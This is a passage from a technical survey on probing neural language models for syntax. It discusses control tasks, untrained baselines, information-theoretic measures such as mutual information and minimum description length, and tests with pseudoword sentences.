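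Zhang and Bowman then cut the probe's training data to 1%. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained network fell below every trained one and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. They suggest that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones.

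This result makes untrained networks harder to use as baselines. A much higher probe score on the trained network than on the untrained one shows that training changed the vectors in a way that helps the probe, but not what changed. The network may have learned to compute trees, or it may just have made parts of speech easier to read, from which the probe can predict many edges. A small gap is ambiguous too. Random weights preserve the identity of nearby words unusually well, so the probe may reach similar scores on the two networks using different information.

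"Untrained" networks also differ in how much of them is random. Hewitt and Manning fed ELMo's trained context-free vectors into their random layer. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, similarly kept BERT's trained input vectors and randomised everything above them. Linear probes on this network rebuilt labelled phrase trees with an F1 score of 51.4, compared with 82.6 for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. (F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found.) Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all of GPT-2's weights, and a linear probe for parts of speech scored 38.8%. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.3% on a baseline like Hewitt and Manning's. The two experiments also differ in data, architecture and probe training, so the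 trained input vectors may not explain the whole difference. But researchers who report a gain over "a random network" have to specify which parts were random.

### Random labels for real words

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the task. Their method, the control task, relies on the distinction between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and its occurrences in sentences. For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows:

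1. Give every word type a random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data.
2. Relabel the training and test sentences, so that every occurrence of a word gets its type's random tag.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe for real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

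The network can't have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising the label assigned to that word.

Dependency edges need a small adjustment because the correct answer for a word is the position of its head, and a fixed position per word type wouldn't work when sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assign each type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Here is an invented example with two sentences, "The chef can run" and "The run tired me".

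| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | adverb | chef | run (last) |
| chef | noun | preposition | run | chef (self) |
| can | auxiliary | noun | run | The (first) |
| run | verb | determiner | (root) | The (first) |
| The | determiner | adverb | run | me (last) |
| run | noun | determiner | tired | The (first) |
| tired | verb | pronoun | (root) | tired (self) |
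| me | pronoun | verb | tired | The (first) |

"Run" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, so its place in the tree changes. The control task labels it a "determiner" and attaches it to the first word of the sentence both times.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo's first layer with sentences from the Penn Treebank. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that here had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For edges, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores each possible head by multiplying the two word vectors through a single matrix. Of these probes, it is the most similar to the structural probe, which also compares two vectors through one matrix.

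| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the MLPs are practically tied on real tags, but the MLPs are more than 20 points ahead on random tags. An extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore poor evidence that the MLP detects something about grammar that the linear probe missed. With edges, the smaller MLP scored slightly higher on the random rule than on English syntax. Even the bilinear probe got 82.4% of the random edges right, so using a simple probe does not rule out memorising.

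### Making a probe more selective

Most of the constraints Hewitt and Liang tried on the probes worked, at least with the right settings. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer tagging MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the one-layer edge MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences helped with tagging, which fits the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random labels. On the edge task, it lowered accuracy on the real labels too much to be useful.

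The exceptions were early stopping and dropout. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on tagging, though it made the edge MLPs more selective. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of both tagging MLPs and left that of both edge MLPs below 1.5, but it raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Researchers had been using dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A control task has no such gap, because its labels follow the same rule in the test sentences, so a probe that memorises them in training also gets them right in testing.

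Hewitt and Liang conclude that linear and bilinear probes are the most selective, but that bilinear probes cannot extract some information about trees, since the most accurate edge probes were MLPs. Their results after tuning for selectivity weaken the second conclusion. The bilinear probe scored 91.0% on real edges, the one-layer MLP 90.5% and the two-layer MLP 92.8%. The two-layer MLP therefore led the bilinear probe by only 1.8 points, and its selectivity was 3.0.

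### Which layer of ELMo knows more grammar?

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained layer on top of ELMo's context-free vectors. The control scores below are calculated from their accuracies and selectivities.

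| Vectors | Linear probe, real tags (%) | Linear probe, random tags (%) | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on the first, and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. The MLP probe is even 0.1 points less accurate on the second layer than on the untrained one. But word identity is also hardest to read from the second layer. A probe there gets nearly the same accuracy while relying less on word identity, so more of its success has to come from something else in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative explanation of the earlier findings, and don't claim to have shown that the second layer is better.

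They describe the second layer as more selective with every probe and on both tasks, but for edges the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 versus 6.2). It was also 5 points more accurate there. Taking selectivity into account changes the comparison between layers much more for parts of speech than for trees.

### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in the training data or, for a new word, the most common label. Such a task does not resemble language, in which "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. They also ask why researchers should penalise a probe for memorising, when so much of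 knowing a language, such as knowing its words, comes from memorising.

The first half of this is true by design. Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only a memoriser could solve, and they describe nearly the same ceiling. The problem is the subtraction. Real tagging also relies partly on lookup, because "the" is a determiner in almost every sentence, and selectivity gives a probe no credit for getting this part right. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. Some discount is right if the claim is that a network works out structure from context, since success that a word list could have produced is no evidence for that. But if the claim is only that the vectors carry grammatical information, there is no reason to subtract the part that comes from individual words.

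The two sides also interpret the probes' errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the MLP had combined two cues, "proper noun" and "ends in -s", into a distinction that ELMo may not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe misrepresents the network more often. Both could be right, since the MLP could make more errors of this particular kind but fewer in total.

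### What control accuracy measures

A different objection is that control accuracy may also depend on the vectors, even though the random labels seem to rule this out. Li and colleagues tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 twice, once as trained and once with all its weights reset. They used a linear probe, an MLP, and a method without a separate probe, which trains 200 artificial tokens, placed in front of the sentence, to make GPT-2 itself output the label.

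| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, reset GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, reset GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| MLP | 69.6 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Trained prompt | 74.5 | 7.7 | 13.1 |

All three methods got much worse at the random labels when GPT-2 was reset to an untrained state. The prompt ranks last on one standard check, selectivity on the trained network, where it scores 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it ranks first on the other standard check, which tests how much a method learns by itself, because on real tags in the reset network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag.

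This means that control accuracy measures the probe and the vectors together, and depends in particular on how easily the probe can identify each word from its vector. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison already relied on this, since the same linear probe scored 65% to 76% on random tags depending on the vectors. Comparing the selectivity of two probes on the same vectors still seems reasonable, as long as both are separate from the network. When the vectors also differ, a change in selectivity can mean either that grammar is easier to read from them or that the words are harder to identify.

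The second of these matters less when control accuracy is steady. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through training. The control scores changed very little, so for many of the properties tested, selectivity rose and fell with the score on the real task. For two properties of dependency trees, the length of a word's edge and the word's depth, selectivity was negative throughout training but rose steadily. A negative value here means that word identity is very easy to read. The rise suggests that information about the tree also became easier to read, although the paper recommends caution in interpreting negative selectivity.

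### Shortcuts other than the word

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a check on probes, and says that a high value shows that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This claim is too strong, because a control task guards against only one shortcut, looking up the word. In Barez and colleagues' own example, a probe for part of speech picks up how common a word is. Word frequency helps predict real tags but not random ones, so a probe that relied on it would look more selective.

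Some recent studies have therefore designed their controls around the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have relied on position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave every position a fixed random label and another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids word lookup by testing its probes only on words that were absent from their training data. This is practical for the study's own task, counting the letters in a word, but it would be difficult for syntax, because the test sentences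 would have to leave out common words such as "the", "of" and "was" and so would not be typical English.

### A control task for whole trees

Hewitt and Liang's edge task doesn't produce trees. A word may attach to itself, and the edges may split the sentence into disconnected pieces, so most pairs of words may have no tree distance between them. The task therefore doesn't provide the distances a structural probe needs for training.

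Researchers have met the same difficulty with other properties that don't belong to single words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) used a control task for parts of speech in six languages, but used untrained networks for names and news topics. A name can span several words, and Aduah and Meyer saw no obvious way to extend the random labels to spans. Arps and colleagues extended them to pairs. Their probe predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains two given words, and their control task gives each pair of word types its own random label. The probe scored 84.4% on the real task, with a selectivity of 59.9. On a simpler task with one label per word, it scored 95.9%, with a selectivity of 16.9. The higher selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that the first probe is better, because, as Arps and colleagues note, there are far more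 pairs of words than words, which makes the control for pairs harder to memorise and automatically raises selectivity.

For whole trees, a control would need a random rule, fixed by word type, that gives every possible sentence a single connected tree. The control trees should also have depths and distances like those of real trees, or the scores on the two won't be comparable. We could easily meet the first requirement by dropping "attach to self" from Hewitt and Liang's three behaviours, making the first word the root, and attaching the last word to the first. But no two words in such a tree are more than three edges apart, while "store" and "food" in the chef sentence are seven apart.

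A rule could build deeper trees by giving each word type a random rank and attaching every word to the nearest word with a higher rank. But a word's place in the tree would then depend on its neighbours, and a structural probe maps each vector separately. If the vectors don't encode the neighbours' identities in a form the probe can use, the probe will get a low control score however well it can memorise, and it will look more selective than it is.

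Controls without the fixed rule are easier to build, but they test something else. Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees show how well a probe can memorise its training sentences, and there is no reason to expect it to succeed on new ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of correct labels between inputs, so that each sequence keeps its internal structure but no longer matches its input. On strings of nested brackets, control probes scored 24%, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes scored 100%. This method could be adapted to treebanks by giving each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length. The trees would have realistic shapes, and the control score would show how much a probe gains from word position, but not how much it gains from word lookup, the shortcut that control tasks were invented to catch.

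## If a sentence already determines its tree, what can a probe measure?

Researchers use control tasks and untrained baselines to try to divide a probe's score into what the network supplied and what the probe learned by itself. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reject this division, arguing that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. If they are right, BERT adds no grammatical information for a probe to measure.

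### The argument from mutual information

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. A coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 16 equally likely tags has 4. The 16 part-of-speech tags in an English treebank come to only 3.61 bits, because some tags are more common than others. The mutual information between a label and a vector is the average amount by which seeing the vector reduces an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the label:

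$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the label, $R$ the vector, $H(T)$ the uncertainty without the vector and $H(T\mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains with it. The label can be a tag, a grammatical relation or a whole tree. The argument has four premises:

1. The amount of grammar that vectors encode is their mutual information with the grammatical labels.
2. The network computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else.
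3. Computation can't add information, so $I(T;f(S))\le I(T;S)$ for any function $f$. This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the sentence could compute $f(S)$ themselves, so being told $f(S)$ gives them nothing new.
4. The network never gives two sentences the same vectors. An ideal predictor could therefore work out the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors hold at least as much information as the sentence.

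Therefore, $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))=I(T;S)$. This result doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as the network maps different sentences to different vectors. It holds for ambiguous sentences too. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the vectors provide no more information than the words about who has the telescope.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) assumed the fourth premise, arguing that there are so many more possible vectors than sentences that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the GPT-style networks that process text from left to right. For any two different prompts, the weights that would give both the same final vector form a set of zero volume. Random initialisation misses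 this set with probability 1, and gradient descent doesn't move the network into it.

They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, found no two with the same vector, and reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2's vectors. The proof doesn't cover BERT, because BERT reads in both directions, but there is little reason to expect it to behave differently. For networks the proof covers, a probe's failure never shows that information is missing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

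### Why the best probe would be the most accurate one

Nobody can calculate $H(T\mid R)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe estimates these probabilities. Its average loss, in bits per label, can never be lower than $H(T\mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound.

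Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the vectors encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate.

They still wanted a baseline and proposed control functions for the purpose. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function changes the vectors, usually by removing everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the difference in information:

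$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

Here $c$ replaces each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the same word, such as one from the older system fastText. They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The table gives the gain in bits for two of these languages.

| Task | Uncertainty without vectors | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
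| Turkish, parts of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| English, dependency labels | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, dependency labels | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, where the probe predicts the relation between two linked words, BERT did better in all eleven, but its largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the total uncertainty.

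Some of the measured gains are negative, but the true gain can't be below zero because, by the data-processing inequality, removing context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data, which left the probes closer to the ideal predictor with fastText's vectors than with BERT's. But if limited data can reverse the sign, these experiments are measuring something other than mutual information.

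Even perfect probes wouldn't help. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the gain would then equal the information a sentence provides about a word's label beyond what the word itself provides. That amount is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, so it would be the same for every network.

### Where the differences between networks come from

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with the same mathematics. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

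$$\text{loss}=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the ideal predictions $p$. A low loss can therefore mean that the vectors are informative or that the probe has learned to predict nearly as well as possible from them.

Combining this equation with the 2020 argument gives a clearer answer than either paper does. $H(T)$ depends only on the language, and $I(T;R)$ is the same for every network that represents different sentences differently. So when a probe has a lower loss on a trained network than on an untrained one, the whole difference must come from the last term. Given its form and training data, the probe got closer to the ideal predictor with the trained network's vectors than with the untrained network's. Comparisons between networks measure this difference, which is usually called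 ease of extraction.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, since their errors differ only by constants. Their experiments are less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these criteria ranks probes very reliably.

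### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give an example in which mutual information is the wrong measure. If someone encrypts a message with a public key, unlimited computing power could still recover the text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with the topic as the original. But no reader with realistic computing power could tell the topic from it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding any in Shannon's sense.

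Their definition limits the predictor to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average loss any member of the family can reach, without the vectors in the first term and with them in the second. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a network can increase the usable information by rearranging what is already in the sentence.

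*Conditional probing* applies this idea to probes and replies to the 2020 argument that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A scheme that gives every sentence its own serial number would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors, but would be useless. Neuroscientists have met the same problem and sometimes call it "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021). If a decoder can identify an object from a late stage of visual processing, a sufficiently powerful decoder can also identify it from the retina, but this doesn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

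The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Pimentel and colleagues had already accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract. They objected that nobody had defined "easier" rigorously, and suggested that future work on probing should do so.

### Charging for what the probe has to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the vectors predict the labels well, she can use a probe to shorten the message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length has to account for the probe too.

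The online code includes this cost without sending the probe. Alice sends the first small block of labels with no compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and $N$ blocks ending at positions $t_1,\dots,t_N$, the total length is

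$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A label costs little if the probe gave it a high probability, and a lot if the probe was confident of another one.

This invented example has 1,600 words and 16 possible tags. Probe A reads vectors from one network and probe B from another. After training on all 1,600 words, both reach 97% accuracy on new sentences.

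| Labels to send | Labels already known | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 400 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.5 | 350 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 500 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 1.5 | 600 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.6 | 480 |
| **Total** | | | **880** | | **2,330** |

Without compression, the message would take 6,400 bits. It takes 880 bits with probe A and 2,330 with probe B, although the two probes have similar accuracy. Probe A learned a pattern after 100 examples, while probe B needed several hundred. The fully trained probes don't affect the total, because nothing is left to send by then.

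Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights. The weights take more bits to send the more precise they have to be and the further they are from a distribution agreed in advance. Training removes units that take more bits to send than they save.

### Code lengths for random tags and untrained networks

On Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, with ELMo's vectors and a probe with two hidden layers, the online code gave these results:

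| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long. Nothing about a new word helps to predict its random tag, so the code has to include information about each word's tag separately. A new word's real tag is often predictable because its vector resembles those of words with the same tag. The variational code reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

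Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the context-free comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the real tags in only two of them, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing only the random seed changed which of ELMo's layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

The untrained networks keep ELMo's context-free vectors but have random matrices in place of all the weights above them. Each cell of the next table gives accuracy and the length of the online code.

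| Task | Context-free vectors | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3%, 462 kb | 95.7%, 294 kb | 97.8%, 192 kb |
| Phrase types | 75.9%, 1,149 kb | 77.6%, 1,081 kb | 86.4%, 570 kb |
| Dependency labels | 80.9%, 175 kb | 90.3%, 106 kb | 94.0%, 74 kb |

For dependency labels, the untrained network is only 3.7 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 43% longer, so code length separates the two networks more clearly. Even so, the untrained layer saves 69 kilobits compared with the context-free vectors, while the trained layer saves 101. Most of the saving on this task comes from mixing neighbouring words together, which random weights can do.

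Training seems to contribute much more for the phrase labels, where the untrained layer provides only 68 of the 579 kilobits saved. With the variational code, however, the untrained layer provides 304 of 578. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, and the codes do rank the networks in the same order, but here they give very different estimates of how much training contributed.

Code length has other limits. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that code length depends on the prior, the distribution over probes that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, so a researcher can favour some probes by choosing a different prior. Code length also keeps growing with the dataset (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*), so raw lengths from treebanks of different sizes aren't comparable.

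Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure how much a learner who has seen a given number of labelled examples gains from the vectors. They say that the 2020 analysis applies only in the limit of infinite data, where pretrained networks serve no purpose. Their measure can be negative. With very few examples of English dependency labels, the probe overfitted to BERT's vectors and predicted worse than it would have with no vectors, while fastText's vectors already helped. Plotting the measure against the number of examples gives a learning curve. The online code is closely related to the area under such a curve, so by 2021 both sides of the dispute were measuring how quickly a probe learns.

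### What a layer adds beyond the word

Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide what a network contributes. *Conditional probing* considers hypothetical vectors that encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on these vectors would score below a probe on word identity. The subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the vectors contain exactly the part of the answer that requires context.

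The solution is to give the probe both. One probe receives the baseline vector joined to the network's vector, and another receives the baseline vector joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates the usable information that the network adds to the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R)$$

The network's vector no longer has to repeat what the word already reveals. This also addresses the problem that Hewitt and Liang raised about ELMo's two layers, where word identity is harder to read from the second. With linear probes and ELMo's context-free vectors as the baseline, the results in bits were:

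| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The first layer still leads on both properties. It keeps most of its advantage for dependency labels but only half for parts of speech, so the other half reflected the second layer encoding the words less well. This supports part of Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about the earlier studies, but it doesn't reverse the ranking the way selectivity did for parts of speech. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that needs context persists into much deeper layers than the subtracted scores suggest.

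### Simple or complex probes?

Conditional probing still requires researchers to choose a family of probes. *Pareto Probing* shows that if they choose by simplicity alone, using the simplest linear probes, the best vectors for tagging are one-hot vectors, which have a separate slot for each word in the vocabulary and encode only the word's identity. Such simple probes can use little beyond that identity, and one-hot vectors provide it in the most convenient form. Choosing by accuracy alone runs into the 2020 argument that a perfect probe measures the language.

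Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity, which they measure in one version by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels. They keep the probes that no other probe beats on both counts and score each representation by the area under the resulting curve. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT scored little better than fastText and sometimes worse. On finding each word's head, which requires the rest of the sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. Fixed random vectors, which encode nothing about English, scored 0.39, almost the same as fastText. In Marathi, where the treebank is very small, BERT scored slightly below fastText.

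A curve over probe complexity avoids the need to pick one probe, but it still requires a definition of complexity. *Conditional probing* treats the probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which seems the most sensible way to read probing results in general. A low score for the structural probe is then evidence against one encoding of the tree and little evidence about others. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly argues that vectors that encode a property in a highly non-linear form can hold a lot of total information but very little usable information.

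### What the network itself could extract

If the question is what a network can do with its own vectors, one option is to use probes with the same form as the network's components. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same form as an attention head, one unit of BERT's attention mechanism. An attention head multiplies the vectors by two matrices, compares the results for every pair of words and turns the comparisons into weights for mixing the words' vectors. They trained new matrices so that the weights would predict the word that each word depends on in the dependency tree.

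They estimate that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The sentences average 15 words, so this is about 2 bits per word, roughly what it takes to pick each word's head from four equally likely candidates. The attention-shaped probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. A version with a single matrix, modelled on the structural probe, extracted at most 23 bits from any of the models. The probes did not score high on an untrained network of the same design, even though its vectors would hold just as much information in Shannon's sense if it gives different sentences different vectors.

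This is good evidence that training makes it possible for BERT's attention heads to extract syntax trees. But when the researchers examined the weights that BERT's actual heads compute, none closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads might cover the tree together, with each following a few grammatical relations, or they might use the vectors for something else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues leave this open and describe their measure as an upper bound on what a head extracts.

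Even if a probe can easily extract information from a vector, then, the network may not use that information. This is true even when the probe has the same form as part of the network. The network may also use information that a linear probe can't extract, because many layers can compute more from a vector than a linear probe can.

Changing the vectors and watching the output tests more directly whether a network uses the structure, but researchers still have to choose a family of maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by matching the network's internal states to the algorithm's and checking that changes to each have the same effects. Most researchers match the states with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, then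 under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Interventions therefore also need a stated limit on how the network may encode the structure.

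## Is the structure that probes recover syntax?

Someone who knew no English grammar could guess most of the edges in "The cat that the dog chased drank the milk". Four of the eight edges join neighbouring words, such as "dog" and "chased". Three more follow from what the words mean, since cats drink milk and dogs chase cats. That leaves only the edge between "that" and "chased".

A probe that relied on such cues could pass the checks described so far. The cues would make the probe look more selective on a control task, just as word frequency would. A comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule out reliance on meaning either, because an untrained network hasn't learned what words mean. Researchers have therefore created both baselines that are given only the suspect cue and test sentences in which that cue is missing or misleading.

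### Guessing a tree without reading the words

A probe can also gain from some trees being much more common than others. If edges have no direction or label, five words can form only 125 different trees, since Cayley's formula gives $n^{n-2}$ trees for $n$ words. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that these trees are not equally likely in real text, so a probe might improve its score just by favouring the common ones.

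Even a tree chosen at random from the 125 possible trees over five words has an expected UUAS of 40%. It contains four of the ten possible edges, so each true edge has a 4 in 10 chance of appearing in it. For $n$ words the expected UUAS is $2/n$, or 10% for a sentence of 20 words. If every edge also has a direction and one of 36 labels, there are just over a billion possible trees over five words, and a random tree gets only one edge in 180 right on average.

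Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used two baselines that ignore the words. One is the left-to-right chain. The other is the majority tree, which they built separately for each sentence length. For five-word sentences, for example, they counted how often the training data links each pair of positions, took the tree with the highest total count, and assigned it to every five-word sentence in the test data.

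On ordinary sentences, a structural probe on the larger BERT scored only 0.078 higher on distance correlation than the majority tree.

### Sentences made of pseudowords

To remove word meaning, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. Adding regular endings to a list of pseudowords that another researcher had checked for plausibility gave them 1,361 word types. In the test portion of the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs wherever they had a pseudoword of the same grammatical form. They left the trees unchanged and kept function words such as "the" and "of". Our chef sentence might become "The flerb who ran to the glane was out of spoth".

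They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both versions of the test data. A probe that uses only syntax should score the same on both, but scores fell for every network. With the perceptron probe, which trains the structural probe's matrix as a parser, UUAS dropped by an average of 15.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

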